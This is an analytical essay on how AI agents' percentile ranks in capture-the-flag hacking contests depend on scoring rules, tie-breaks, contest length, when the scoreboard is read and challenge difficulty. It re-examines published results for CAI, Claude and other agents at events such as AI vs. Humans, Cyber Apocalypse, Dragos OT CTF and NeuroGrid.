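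However, steeper curves have little effect on a claim such as "top 5%". If five human teams each solve a challenge that no agent can, they move ahead of an agent that solved everything else. In a field of 500, this lowers the agent's percentile by at most one point. The curve can affect who wins, but the agent's percentile depends mostly on the hundreds of teams below it.

LakeCTF's qualifier in November 2025 had 498 teams on its scoreboard. According to CTFtime (2025), most totals below about 40th place were multiples of 100, such as 1,700 or 1,400, presumably because those teams had solved only challenges whose value had fallen to the 100-point minimum. So dynamic scoring ranked most of the field in much the same order as counting solves would have. Only the leading teams had many points from challenges that few teams solved.

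OtterSec calls steeper curves a stopgap that will be hard to sustain as models improve. Steeper curves work only while agents still can't solve some challenges. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by Include Security, a security testing company that competes in these contests, reports that this was still true of DEF CON and the German contest hxp, where the challenges that AI could not solve decided the winner. LakeCTF has also tried the more drastic step of banning language models completely. Its organisers say in *The no-LLM policy* that they will rely on trust because they can't enforce the ban.

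### First-solve bonuses and ties

Some contests also recognise the first team to solve a challenge, which players call "first blood". If first blood earns bonus points, speed can affect the ranking even between teams with different numbers of solves. AI vs. Humans evidently had no such bonus, because CAI finished with exactly one point per solve even though its developers report that it solved one challenge before every other team. A one-point bonus would have raised its score from 19 to 20, level with any human team that had solved every challenge without being first on any of them.

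Teams that solved the same challenges have equal scores whatever the decay curve, so organisers need a tie-break, usually time. Hack Club FERI, for instance, ranks the player who reached the tied score first above the other. Under this kind of rule, the time of the last solve decides the order. A team that solves 18 challenges in the first hour and its nineteenth in hour 40 ranks below a team that works slowly but finishes its nineteenth in hour 39. If the organisers added up all the solve times instead, the first team would rank higher.

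Ties can involve a large part of the field. At the LakeCTF qualifier, 121 teams finished with exactly 100 points and took places 378 to 498, according to CTFtime. An AI entry that solved only one 100-point challenge could have ranked anywhere from the top 76% to last.

At BSidesSF in March 2026, the top 16 of the 688 teams listed on CTFtime tied at 6,244 points. They had solved every challenge, according to Include Security, and speed decided their order. Every challenge had at least 25 solves, so none was rare enough to earn a high score under dynamic scoring. Include Security's own team came 17th, 179 points behind, probably the value of one challenge. If it had solved that challenge too, it could have finished anywhere from 1st to 17th, depending on its speed.

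### Nineteen of 20 at AI vs. Humans

The best-known "top 5%" result comes from AI vs. Humans, where four AI entries each solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Petrov and Volkov list them in 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd place. They explain that the faster team ranks higher when two teams have the same number of solves, so the four entries ranked differently only because of their speed.

The next AI entry, in 34th place, had 18 solves, so all 14 teams from 20th to 33rd place must have had 19. At least nine of them must have been human teams, even if Hack The Box is right to count a fifth AI team with that score. The tie runs from the top 12.7% to the top 20.9% of the 158 active teams, or from the top 5.0% to the top 8.2% of registered teams. If the organisers had given all 14 teams the average of their places, each would have been in the top 16.8% of active teams, or the top 6.6% of registered ones.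 The "top 5%" in Palisade's headline therefore depends on CAI having been the fastest of the 14, as well as on the generous choice to count all registered teams.

The missing challenge limited how high an AI entry could finish. About 14% of the participating human teams solved it, according to Anthropic, and no AI entry did. However fast an AI entry was, it therefore could not rank above the 19 human teams that solved every challenge. Hack The Box reports that AI teams had been in the top 20 earlier in the contest, before this challenge left them one flag behind. If CAI had solved it, its speed would have put it between 1st and 20th, or between the top 0.6% and the top 12.7% of active teams.

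Dynamic scoring would have made the challenge CAI didn't solve worth more than the others, but it would hardly have changed CAI's place. About 21 human teams solved that challenge (14 per cent of about 150), and 19 of them had already finished ahead of CAI by solving everything. At most two or three more teams could have overtaken CAI, which would have put it at about 22nd.

It is unclear why the AI entries failed. Hack The Box offers two guesses, which it says it has not confirmed. The challenge may have required players to read hidden information from a program's memory while it was running, or its code may have been so scrambled that players had to extract and reorder it first. The first guess assumes that AI agents can only read code, not run it, which is doubtful for agents whose harnesses let them execute commands, as CAI's did. Anthropic points out that this challenge also had the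 lowest solve rate among human teams, so it may simply have been the hardest on the board rather than evidence of a weakness specific to AI.

### Claude's late start

Claude was one of the AI entries with 19 solves, and it ranked lower within the tie because it started 32 minutes late. Anthropic subtracted the delay from Claude's solve times and calculates that Claude would have come 22nd of 161 teams instead of 30th.

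Starting 32 minutes earlier, about 1% of the 48-hour contest, would have moved Claude up eight places, from the top 18.6% to the top 13.7%. The delay mattered this much only because the teams around Claude had the same number of solves. If Claude had finished with one more solve than they did, or one fewer, starting earlier would not have moved it past any of those eight teams.

The calculation assumes that Claude would have solved the same challenges in the same order and at the same pace. That is reasonable, since the other teams couldn't interfere with Claude and the points for each challenge didn't depend on when it was solved. Still, the late start was part of the AI entry's performance, as it would be for a human team, so 30th place is the result Anthropic's entry achieved, while 22nd is an estimate of how fast Claude was once it was running.

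OtterSec argues that when AI gets close to the maximum score, the remaining differences between teams are essentially flukes. One team's model may happen to take the right steps, or the team may be able to pay for more computing. Claude's result partly supports this, because the late start lowered its rank by eight places. Its speed also came partly from several copies of Claude working on different challenges at once, and Anthropic suggests that running one copy for each of the 20 challenges might have been faster still. But finishing 19 challenges sooner than another team is a real difference in performance and not pure chance, though it reflects the whole AI entry more than the model's skill.

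Anthropic also states that an on-time Claude would have been first among the eight AI teams. This doesn't fit Petrov and Volkov's scoreboard, where 22nd place is directly behind CAI and Palisade's own Claude Code agent. Claude would therefore have been third among the AI entries, and would have needed 20th place to be first. Anthropic and Palisade may have used different versions of the scoreboard, since they also disagree on the number of AI teams.

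## How event length and the time of reading change the rank

A team's rank can change much more over a whole contest than Claude's did because of its late start at AI vs. Humans. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI fell more than 800 places after its last solve.

### Why a rank changes from hour to hour

An AI agent can start on the challenges as soon as the contest opens and work without sleeping, and its operators can run many copies at once. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes a week of exercises on Hack The Box's training platform in which one researcher watched several copies of CAI, each working on its own task. Human teams may start after work or the next day, and they stop to sleep. In the first few hours, the scoreboard therefore ranks a running agent against a field in which many teams haven't started.

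Suppose an agent solves A challenges early on and nothing afterwards. A human team starts s hours into the contest, plays for a fraction f of the time from then on, and solves r challenges per hour of play. It passes the agent after about

t = s + (A + 1) / (f × r)

hours. If the agent has 12 solves, and the team starts six hours late, plays eight hours in every 24 and solves one challenge per hour of play, it passes the agent at hour 45. In a 48-hour contest the human team finishes ahead. In a 24-hour contest it has only six solves by the end and finishes far behind, although neither side is any better or worse at solving challenges.

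Waiting time can also distort comparisons of speed. In the Hack The Box exercises, CAI solved 18 challenges in a total of about 42 minutes, while the first human solves took a total of almost ten days. The authors therefore describe CAI as 346 times faster. But three challenges rated "very easy" make up 95% of the human time. CAI solved one of them in 19 seconds, while the first human solve is listed at four days and 19 hours. Nobody needs that long for a very easy challenge, so the clock was probably running before anyone tried it. Without those three challenges, the ratio falls to about 20. On the platform's larger "machine" tasks, which the authors say people play much more competitively, the first human solvers were faster overall, taking 16 hours to CAI's 27.

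### Stall, stop and catching up

A team's rank can fall only when other teams pass it. How to interpret a fall in an AI entry's rank depends on what the entry is doing at the time. It may still be solving challenges, but more slowly than the teams behind it. It may have stalled, meaning it keeps running but solves little or nothing more. Or its operators may have stopped it.

An AI team's score stays flat on the scoreboard whether its agent has stalled or its operators have stopped it. Only a stall is evidence of the AI entry's limits, since a stopped agent might have solved more challenges if left running. Readers therefore need to know when the agent was running.

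Alias Robotics stopped CAI before the end of all four 2025 contests in which CAI played against people. The percentages below use the number of registered teams as the denominator for both readings.

| Contest | Length | When CAI ran | Peak rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 48 hours | First 3 hours | 6th (top 1.5%) | 20th (top 5.0%) |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 5 days | First 3 hours | 22nd (top 0.3%) | 859th (top 10.6%) |
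| Dragos OT CTF | 48 hours | First 24 hours, with idle periods | 1st (top 0.1%) | 6th (top 0.5%) |
| Pointer Overflow | 63 days | 24 hours in blocks, from day 51 | 14th (top 2.2%) | 21st (top 3.3%) |

Stopping CAI early may have made little difference at AI vs. Humans. Its developers ended the run with only one challenge left, and CAI might well not have solved it, since no other AI entry did.

### Cyber Apocalypse: three hours out of five days

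Cyber Apocalypse is the clearest case of an agent being stopped early. Alias Robotics switched CAI off after the first three hours, so the agent could not respond as other teams passed it.

Sources differ on how long the contest lasted. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI used three of 72 available hours. CTFtime lists the contest as running for five days, from 13:00 UTC on 21 March to 12:59 on 26 March, and the event page of Hack The Box, the organiser, gives the same length. The organiser's figure is more reliable, so CAI ran for 2.5% of the contest, and human teams had about 117 hours left to pass it.

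The size of the board is less disputed. The contest had 62 challenges containing 77 flags, because some challenges had several. CAI solved 20 of the challenges (32%) and captured 30 of the flags (39%). Alias Robotics uses the flag count, which is more flattering, in its summary table.

The final rank compares three hours of CAI with up to five days of human play. In that time, 858 teams earned more points than CAI did in three hours, and the other 3,135 active teams didn't. CAI's speed is impressive, but the rank doesn't show where it would have finished after running for five days. To match the four students from Kottayam, who came 487th, it would have needed 41% more points. It might have earned them in the next few hours, or it might already have solved nearly everything it could.

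The peak rank doesn't settle this either, because the 0.3% in the table divides CAI's 22nd place at hour three by all 8,129 registered teams, including the half that never scored and any that started only on the second day. If 1,000 teams had scored by hour three, for example, 22nd place would have been the top 2.2% of them.

### Dragos: the lead, the plateau and the pause

The contest run by Dragos, an industrial security company, is much better documented. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Alias Robotics gives the leading teams' scores at several times during the contest. The table shows the scores of CAI and the five teams that finished above it, before any deductions for hints.

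| Team | Hour 1 | Hour 7 | Hour 24 | Hour 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gr1dGuardi4ns | 2,100 | 8,700 | 18,900 | 19,900 |
| hxteam | 1,300 | 8,100 | 11,500 | 19,900 |
| OTóż.to | 2,900 | 8,700 | 14,700 | 19,900 |
| Adamastor | 2,900 | 10,900 | 16,300 | 18,900 |
| TugaPwners | 2,100 | 10,900 | 12,900 | 18,900 |
| CAI | 2,100 | 11,700 | 18,900 | 18,900 |

At hour two, CAI trailed Gr1dGuardi4ns by 2,900 points to 7,300. The paper attributes the slow start to a series of short challenges that needed a person's help. CAI then solved 12 challenges in a row, took the lead at hour seven and extended it to 1,600 points at hour eight.

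CAI passed 15,000 points after 8.57 hours and then solved nothing for more than four hours. Its score was 15,100 at both hour ten and hour 13, and Gr1dGuardi4ns had retaken the lead by hour ten with 15,900. According to the paper, CAI paused its attempts during this period, so it may not have been stuck. Its score later rose to 17,100 by hour 19 and 18,900 at hour 20.3, so the scoreboard at hour 13 did not show the limit of what it could solve.

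That was its last solve. Only two challenges remained. No team solved "Kiddy Tags – 1", and only the top three teams solved "Moot Force", a 1,000-point program. CAI tried Moot Force several times, sometimes with human assistance, and failed. So CAI seems to have been stuck in the last hours before the pause at hour 24, and it was not running on the second day.

The authors give two explanations for stopping CAI after 24 hours. When describing their method, they say they had decided to restrict play to the first 24 hours to keep the experiment reproducible. When discussing limitations, they cite diminishing returns, resource management, and remaining challenges that were beyond the agent's abilities. The second explanation would mean that they stopped CAI because it had stalled. Computing costs probably weren't the main reason, because Alias Robotics' *Case Studies*, a marketing page, puts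 the cost of the 24-hour exercise at €1.44.

Judging by the scores, the pause mattered very little, although the paper attributes CAI's sixth place to it. At hour 24 CAI was still level with Gr1dGuardi4ns on points and ahead of everyone else. (The paper's text says CAI left the top three at hour 21, which doesn't fit its own figures.) Three teams then finished above CAI because they solved Moot Force. Adamastor and TugaPwners finished with the same 32 solves as CAI, and probably ranked higher because CAI lost points for hints. According to Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year*, the organisers deducted a point for each hint on the hardest challenges, and those two teams finished on exactly 18,900. CAI had taken every available hint, so its official total was probably a few points lower.

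Another 24 hours could therefore have helped CAI only if it had solved Moot Force or the challenge that no team solved. Dragos counts 33 challenges and Alias Robotics counts 34, presumably because Dragos leaves out the unsolved one. If so, only Moot Force could have helped CAI. Solving it would have put CAI close to the top three, but nothing in CAI's earlier attempts suggests that it was about to do so.

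Human teams also gained more points on the second day than the paper's discussion implies. It gives their gain as only 1,000 points, the difference between the winners' final score and CAI's. That is correct for Gr1dGuardi4ns, but hxteam and TugaPwners, which had been further behind, gained 8,400 and 6,000 points.

The paper's measure of how much CAI slowed down has a related problem. CAI earned 1,671 points per hour up to hour seven and 176 per hour from then to the end, a ratio of 9.5, compared with 5.5 for the top five human teams. But CAI was switched off for more than half of the later period. If the later period ends at hour 24 for both, CAI's rate fell by a factor of 3.9 and the human teams' by 4.3. So CAI slowed about as much as they did while it was playing, as one would expect if everyone was running out of easy challenges.

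### Pointer Overflow: arriving in week eight

In Pointer Overflow, by contrast, the agent started weeks after the human teams. CTFtime lists it as a contest designed for beginners, with 80 challenges released in weekly waves of ten from 14 September 2025. CAI entered on 4 November, day 51, and solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours. After 60 hours, of which Alias Robotics ran it for only 24, it had 58 solves and 11,500 points. CAI peaked at 14th of 635 teams and finished 21st.

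This peak is better evidence of skill than the one at Cyber Apocalypse, even though its percentile is worse. After seven weeks, few of the 635 teams can still have been waiting to start, so CAI passed most of them by solving more than they had. The field was weaker, though, and some teams had probably lost interest long before then.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare CAI's 60 hours with the 31 to 54 days that the top three teams took to reach the maximum of 16,000 points. The comparison is unfair because the challenges were released in waves, and nobody could solve one before its release. If the first wave opened with the contest, the eighth opened on 2 November. The top three had all 16,000 points by 5 November, about three days later. CAI had every challenge available from the start of its run and could work on many in parallel.

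The authors also calculate that CAI solved challenges 17 times as fast as the leaders during its first 30 hours. But the leaders already had between 14,900 and 15,300 points when CAI entered, so they had at most 1,100 left to win. All three reached the maximum within a minute of one another. The authors infer that the teams had run out of solvable challenges, but that doesn't explain why they all did so at almost the same time. Perhaps the organisers opened or repaired a last challenge then, in which case the leaders' final day is even weaker evidence of their speed.

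### Would CAI have cleared the board?

The authors also claim that CAI would have reached 16,000 points in about 80 hours of elapsed time. They don't show the calculation, but CAI earned 11,500 points in 60 hours, or about 192 per hour, and at that rate it would have reached 16,000 in about 83 hours.

Such a line is accurate only if CAI would have solved the last 22 challenges as fast as the first 58, but CAI had already slowed down. It solved 5.2 challenges per hour in the first 8.5 hours, then only 14 more in the next 51.5. At that later rate, the remaining 22 would have taken another 81 hours, for a total of 141.

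Even that is generous, because the remaining challenges were the ones CAI had not solved when it could choose from all of them. It may never have tried some of them, but on average they were probably harder. If CAI ran throughout the first 8.5 hours, it solved 14 of the 36 remaining challenges, or 39%, in its other 15.5 hours of running time. If it had kept solving 39% of the remaining challenges every 15.5 hours, it would have had about 13 left after the first additional period and eight after the second. This is only a rough model, but it fits the other contests better than a straight line does.

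Neurogrid, where CAI played against other AI teams, comes closest to a direct test. Alias Robotics had improved the agent's endurance after Pointer Overflow and ran it for about 43 hours. It earned 9,692 points in the first hour. At that rate it would have reached its final score of 33,917 in three and a half hours, but it had 20,842 points at hour six and averaged about 350 per hour after that, a tenth of its average over the first six hours. It finished with 41 of the 45 flags. The authors say CAI maintained an average of 787 points per hour, which is roughly correct but doesn't show the slowdown.

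CAI left some challenges unsolved in all five contests. It might have solved them all at Pointer Overflow, where the challenges were meant for learners and more than nine days remained when Alias Robotics stopped the agent. The company could have found out by leaving it running. Even with the maximum score, CAI would probably have placed no higher than fourth, since three teams had already reached it and ties usually go to the team that reached the score first.

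### What a peak rank is good for

A team's peak rank is its best rank at any point in the contest, so it can never be worse than its final rank. CAI spent an hour in first place at Dragos, but other teams also led. Adamastor and OTóż.to shared the highest score at hour one, Gr1dGuardi4ns led at hour two, and Adamastor was ahead again at hour five. Comparing CAI's peak with the final ranks of human teams favors CAI, because it uses CAI's best rank but not theirs.

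On its marketing page, Alias Robotics lists first place "between competition hours 7.0 and 8.0" among CAI's results and advertises a 37% speed advantage over the top five human teams. The 37% figure compares average points per hour up to the 10,000-point mark, and one slow starter, hxteam, lowers the human average. CAI reached 10,000 points less than ten minutes before Adamastor, the fastest human team, which makes it about 3% faster. The comparison also depends on the milestone, since CAI was first to 10,000 and 15,000 points but only seventh to 5,000 among the teams that finished in the top ten.

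The time of reading also changes the company's overall figure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI outperformed 99% of teams on average, based on its peak rank in each of the five contests. With their field sizes and CAI's final ranks, the average is 94.4%, which is still a strong record.

A peak can still be useful evidence of speed if the source gives the hour, the number of solves at that hour and the number of teams that had started. At Dragos, CAI had 23 solves after seven hours, and several experienced teams were playing from the first hour. This supports the claim that CAI could keep pace with strong human teams on the easier part of that board. For someone who has to analyse an intrusion overnight, the first seven hours may matter more than the second day. A fairer comparison would start each team's clock when it first opens a challenge. Petrov and Volkov use times measured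 this way from Hack The Box in a separate part of their analysis.

An entry's peak rank can't show how it would have finished. At hour three, an agent that has solved everything it can may have the same rank as one that is halfway through. Claude, for example, was 4th early in the Airbnb contest, then stalled and fell to 39th.

### Short and long events

An agent that starts fast and then stalls usually ranks higher in a short contest. If Dragos had ended after eight hours, CAI would have won. After 24 hours it would have been first or second, depending on hints, and after 48 it was sixth. A long contest helps an agent that keeps solving through the night, but CAI's record offers little evidence of that beyond the first day.

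The effect of length also depends on the scoring rule and how hard the board is. If many teams can finish the board and ties go to the faster team, an agent can keep its early lead however long the contest lasts, because later teams can equal its score but not pass it. On a hard board, each extra day gives people more time to solve challenges the agent can't.

Score decay makes a long contest worse for such an agent. Hack.lu CTF 2025 lasted 48 hours and based the value of each challenge on the number of solves. Early in a contest like this, few teams have solved the easy challenges, so they are still worth a lot. In the earlier example, a challenge's value falls from 500 to 100 points as 50 teams solve it. Under that rule, an agent with ten easy solves at hour three, each shared with nine other teams, has 4,880 points, and a human team with six of the same solves has 2,928. By the end, 50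 teams have solved each easy challenge, and the human team has added two hard ones that only ten teams solved. The agent now has 1,160 points and the human team has 1,672. If every challenge were worth the same, the agent would still be ahead by ten solves to eight.

Rules that base points on when a team solves a challenge have the opposite effect. If teams kept the value a challenge had when they solved it, the agent in this example would finish with at least 4,880 points and the human team with at most 4,000. *capture the flag* gives the rules for a 2025 student contest with finals at the University of North Dakota, including a bonus for solving challenges quickly. An agent could stop after the first hours of such a contest and keep the points it earned for speed.

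Organisers can also release challenges in stages instead of all at once, as Patchstack's *General Rules* allowed for a 36-hour contest in 2024. An agent left running has a new chance to be first after each release, while one that its operators switch off after three hours misses the later challenges.

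## Task difficulty: fast on easy challenges, stalled on hard ones

Once an agent stops scoring, only teams that can solve challenges it can't will overtake it. How many teams can do that depends on how hard the challenges are, so the same number of solves can give a very different rank on another set of challenges.

### From solves to rank

A team's rank is a count of the teams ahead of it:

rank = 1 + number of teams with a higher score

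One more solve moves a team past every team that was tied with it or just ahead. Where many teams have similar scores, that can be hundreds of places.

Petrov and Volkov list enough AI entries in two contests to estimate what a solve was worth at different points on the scoreboard.

| Contest | Challenges solved | Rank | Places per extra solve | Share of active teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 14 to 18 of 20 | 65–66 to 34 | about 8 | 5% |
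| AI vs. Humans | 18 to 19 of 20 | 34 to 20–33 | 1 to 14 | 1–9% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 2 to 3 of 62 | 3,199 to 2,953 | 246 | 6% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 3 to 5 of 62 | 2,953 to 2,496 | 229 | 6% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 5 to 20 of 62 | 2,496 to 859 | 109 | 3% |

These are averages, and Cyber Apocalypse ranked teams by points, so a hard challenge there was worth more places than an easy one. Still, thousands of teams had solved only a few challenges, and each easy solve took an agent past about 6% of the active teams. Higher in the ranking, each solve took it past about 3%. CAI passed 78% of the active teams while solving less than a third of the challenges.

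A challenge affects the order of the teams only if some solve it and others don't. If the organisers of AI vs. Humans had added ten challenges that every active team could solve, CAI would have finished with 29 of 30 (97%). With ten impossible challenges instead, it would have finished with 19 of 30 (63%). It would have come 20th in both cases, tie-breaks aside.

For the same reason, a solve rate from one contest doesn't predict a percentile in another, as Claude's results at picoCTF and AI vs. Humans showed. In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, Qiushi describes a team of Claude agents that ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026. It solved 40 of 44 challenges (91%) and came 20th of 362 teams (top 5.5%). CAI solved 95% of the challenges at AI vs. Humans but only made the top 12.7% of active teams.

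### Choosing the board for the agent

An organiser who sets the difficulty also partly determines where an agent will finish. Palisade did this deliberately at AI vs. Humans. Before the contest, it tested its React&Plan agent on older challenges in Hack The Box's style and set the difficulty so that the agent should solve about half. It also used only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that an agent could work on without connecting to another machine.

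Palisade had a sensible reason for this choice, since the event was a pilot and a contest where every agent scores zero or full marks reveals little about the agents. But the choice also partly determined the result in advance. React&Plan was unlikely to finish at the bottom, and any better agent would finish above it. At about eight places per solve, the expected ten solves would have put React&Plan near 98th place, in the top 62% of active teams or the top 24% of registered ones.

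It actually solved 14, and four other agents solved 19. Petrov and Volkov write that this far exceeded their expectations, so they clearly didn't plan a "top 5%" result. But the calibration made one possible. If a fairly plain agent can solve half the challenges, few are likely to be too hard for the best agents, and in this contest only one was too hard for them.

A week later, the same agent played at Cyber Apocalypse, where nobody had tailored the challenges to it, and solved 2 of 62. Its harness couldn't handle the two thirds that required an external machine. It solved roughly 10% of the remaining 21 or so, compared with 70% at AI vs. Humans. By the same calculation, Palisade's Claude Code agent went from 95% to about 24%. The harness therefore explains only part of the drop in solve rate. The remaining challenges were probably harder, or of kinds the agents handled less well.

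### The Airbnb contest: 13 solves in an hour, two in two days

Claude's result at the Airbnb contest shows what happens when a contest has many easy challenges and many hard ones. The contest was invitation-only, ran from 24 to 26 June 2025, and allowed at most five people per team.

Anthropic reports that Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges within 60 minutes, which put it in 4th place among about 180 teams, the top 2.2%. At that pace it would have solved all 30 in about two hours and 20 minutes. Instead it solved two more over the next two days and finished 39th, in the top 22%.

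A simple model reproduces this shape. Give each challenge its own solve rate λ, the number of times per hour that the agent would be expected to solve it if it could keep starting afresh. The chance of solving the challenge by hour t is then 1 − e^(−λt), and adding up the chances gives the expected score:

expected solves by time t = Σ (1 − e^(−λt))

The following numbers are illustrative, chosen to resemble Claude's result rather than estimated from Anthropic's data. The agent has a solve rate of 3 per hour on each of 13 challenges, which take it an average of 20 minutes each, and 0.03 per hour on each of two others, which take it an average of 33 hours each. Its rate on the other 15 is zero. An imaginary human team has a rate of 0.02 per hour on each of the 30 challenges, so it is slow on all of them but can solve any of them given enough time.

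| Hours played | Agent's expected solves | Human team's expected solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| 48 | 14.5 | 18.5 |

The human team moves ahead at about hour 32.

Running more copies of the agent wouldn't help much. If twice the computing power doubled its solve rate on every challenge, the agent would have 13.1 solves after an hour and 14.9 after 48. It would finish the easy challenges sooner but still solve none of the 15 with a rate of zero.

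Two days of play can't establish that a solve rate is zero. If the 15 unsolved challenges each had a solve rate of 0.001 per hour, the agent would still have a 49% chance of solving none of them in 48 hours. A stall therefore shows that the agent would solve the remaining challenges very slowly, if at all.

Some evidence suggests that AI models can solve some of the hard challenges but take longer to do so. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026), a review by a contest player who works in mobile security, describes Meta's tests of its Muse Spark 1.1 model on Cybench, a set of 40 public, professional-level challenges. The model typically needed about 20,000 tokens (the units of text that a model produces) to solve a challenge, but the hardest ones it solved took between 240,000 and 360,000. If Meta had stopped every attempt at 100,000 tokens, it would probably have concluded that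 the model couldn't solve those challenges.

The model also assumes that each rate stays constant. A real agent can get stuck repeating a wrong idea, which lowers its chances over time, and a person who notices can raise them again.

### PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier: no solves to rank

When a contest's challenges are hard enough, an agent solves none of them, as happened to Claude at PlaidCTF despite many attempts. Anthropic therefore expected little from Claude at the DEF CON qualifier eight days later, and it solved nothing there either.

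Claude scored zero in PlaidCTF, as did about 70% of the teams, so its place could be anything from just outside the top 30% to last. None of these percentiles measures Claude's ability, because a model that came close to solving several challenges would have the same rank as one that couldn't open the files.

A single solve at PlaidCTF would have put Claude in the top 30%. At Cyber Apocalypse, five solves put Palisade's Claude Code agent only in the top 31% of registered teams. A future claim of "top 30%" at a contest like PlaidCTF could rest on one challenge, so for teams with few solves, the number of solves matters more than the percentile.

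An agent with a 14% chance of solving each of 20 challenges would fail all of them only about one time in 20. Solving none of the 20 is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent's average chance on those challenges was below 14%, however many other teams also failed.

### NeuroGrid: where the AI teams' lead peaked

NeuroGrid, a contest Hack The Box ran from 20 to 23 November 2025, allows a comparison of AI teams and human-only teams by challenge difficulty. Both groups worked on the same 36 challenges for 72 hours, in separate versions of the contest. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the AI teams' agents, so the results don't describe agents working alone. Hack The Box also sells security training, so it has a commercial interest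 in the report's advice to keep investing in skilled people.

On very easy challenges, AI teams had a solve rate of 42.6%, compared with 19.1% for human-only teams. On easy ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The company also calculated the ratio of the AI teams' rate to the human-only teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged these ratios within each difficulty level. The average ratio was 2.40 on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 on medium ones, and fell to 2.97 on hard ones.

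AI teams therefore still solved hard challenges about three times as often as human-only teams did. The drop from the medium level may come mostly from a few challenges that no AI team solved. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by the operator of the fifth-place AI entry, lists three such challenges out of 36: a medium binary exploitation challenge, a hard one, and a hard blockchain challenge.

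If Hack The Box counted each challenge that no AI team solved as a ratio of zero, those challenges lowered the averages. 0ca's account lists eight hard challenges, including two that no AI team solved. If these were all the hard challenges, the ratio averaged 3.96 on the other six. Leaving out unsolved challenges also raises the medium average to about 4.4. So on the hard challenges that AI teams could solve, their lead was nearly as large as on the medium ones. This resembles the model of the Airbnb contest, in which a challenge is either quick for the agent or close to impossible.

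0ca's own entry also did worse on hard challenges. It solved all nine very easy challenges listed, eight of nine easy ones and eight of nine medium ones, but only four of eight hard ones, plus most of a fifth. The easy one it missed was a web challenge that other AI teams solved, so the labels, which describe difficulty for people, don't always match how hard a challenge is for an agent.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. CAI won the AI version with 41 of 45 flags, which fits that count if its four missing flags belonged to four different challenges. The comparison slightly favours people, because the best of 958 human teams will tend to be further above average than the best of 120 AI teams, but the winning human team did solve the three challenges that no AI team solved.

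The comparison of averages favours the AI teams instead. More than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge solved none, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Connecting an agent to the contest platform took some technical skill, so the AI teams probably included fewer beginners. If so, some of their overall lead, which Hack The Box puts at 3.2 times, came from differences in who entered each version rather than from the agents.

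Accounts differ on how much of this lead remained among the strongest teams. The report's main text says that it shrank to 2.84 times in the top 25%, 2.3 times in the top 10% and 1.69 times in the top 5%, and Help Net Security repeats the last figure. But the report's cover gives a 70% higher solve rate for teams that completed one challenge. The summary gives the two rates as 27% and 16%, which is also a ratio of 1.69. The Hack The Box press release attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams".

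The press release must be wrong about that, because rates this low can't describe the top 5%. The top 5% of 120 AI teams is six teams, and 0ca captured 84% of the flags in fifth place. Even if the sixth team had captured none, the six would have averaged about 70%. The 27% and 16% fit the teams with at least one solve. The rates across all teams that made an attempt are then 19.6% and 7.4%, which is plausible given the rates on the two easier levels.

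The ratio of 27% to 16% is therefore for teams with at least one solve. The top 5% could have had the same ratio by coincidence. For example, if the six best AI teams solved 85% of the challenges, the 48 best human-only teams would have needed to solve about 50%. Or someone at the company may have attached the figure to the wrong group. Until Hack The Box publishes the rates for the top 5%, the 1.69 ratio is weak evidence about elite teams.

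Some later coverage also makes these results look more recent than they are. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) reports the 36 and 32 solves alongside figures from the company's 2026 contest for corporate teams, without mentioning NeuroGrid. Readers would assume that the best AI team fell four challenges short in 2026. Help Net Security correctly places the result at NeuroGrid in November 2025. The 2026 contest had a different set of challenges, which 15 teams completed.

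### Hard challenges in 2026

AI entries still stall at the hardest contests in 2026, at least in results published up to July. The best entries now solve every challenge at easy and medium contests.

This changed within a year at BSidesSF. In 2025, according to Include Security, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and the company's tester doesn't think easier challenges were the main reason. Agents could solve everything except a few challenges about finding information in public sources. They solved difficult binary exploitation challenges that the tester thinks would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier.

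Kabir (2026), who competed with a top-ten international team until the end of 2025, describes the same change in *The CTF scene is dead*. When GPT-4 came out, players could solve many medium challenges with a single prompt, but mostly not hard ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then enabled agents to solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. According to Kabir, GPT-5.5 can solve, with one prompt, some memory-corruption challenges rated "Insane", Hack The Box's highest level. Kabir gives no count of attempts and failures, so this account rests on an experienced player's judgement.

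Agents made less progress at the expert contests. Include Security reports that at the DEF CON finals in August 2025, language models helped greatly with two challenges but little with the rest. By December, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp on their own. After BSidesSF in March 2026, the company still judged that agents couldn't solve most of the challenges at either expert contest without help. Players told the company that models struggle most with challenges that require detailed knowledge of poorly documented software, and with puzzle types that have few published solutions.

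Kabir accepts that AI can't solve everything at DEF CON but thinks this is a poor defence of the format, because few people reach the hardest finals, and they get there through easier qualifiers that agents may soon dominate. Most published percentiles come from open online contests, where agents have improved most, so an AI team can rank high in them and still stall at the expert level.

AI agents had mixed results at the DEF CON qualifier in May 2026. The Brazilian team pwn de queijo solved 20 challenges and came 28th of 686 teams. Dozens of people on the team used AI, under a rule that people had to lead the work. CloudLabs UFSCar describes two of the challenges. In one, players had to decode a recorded radio signal. When they ran out of ideas, they had agents try many possible encodings. None worked, although another team found the answer. In the other, a person realised that a checksum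 could reveal the missing part of a login cookie, and an agent worked out the timestamp needed to use it. Claude had solved nothing at the qualifier a year earlier, but the two results aren't comparable because the Brazilian team's score doesn't show what its agents could have solved alone.

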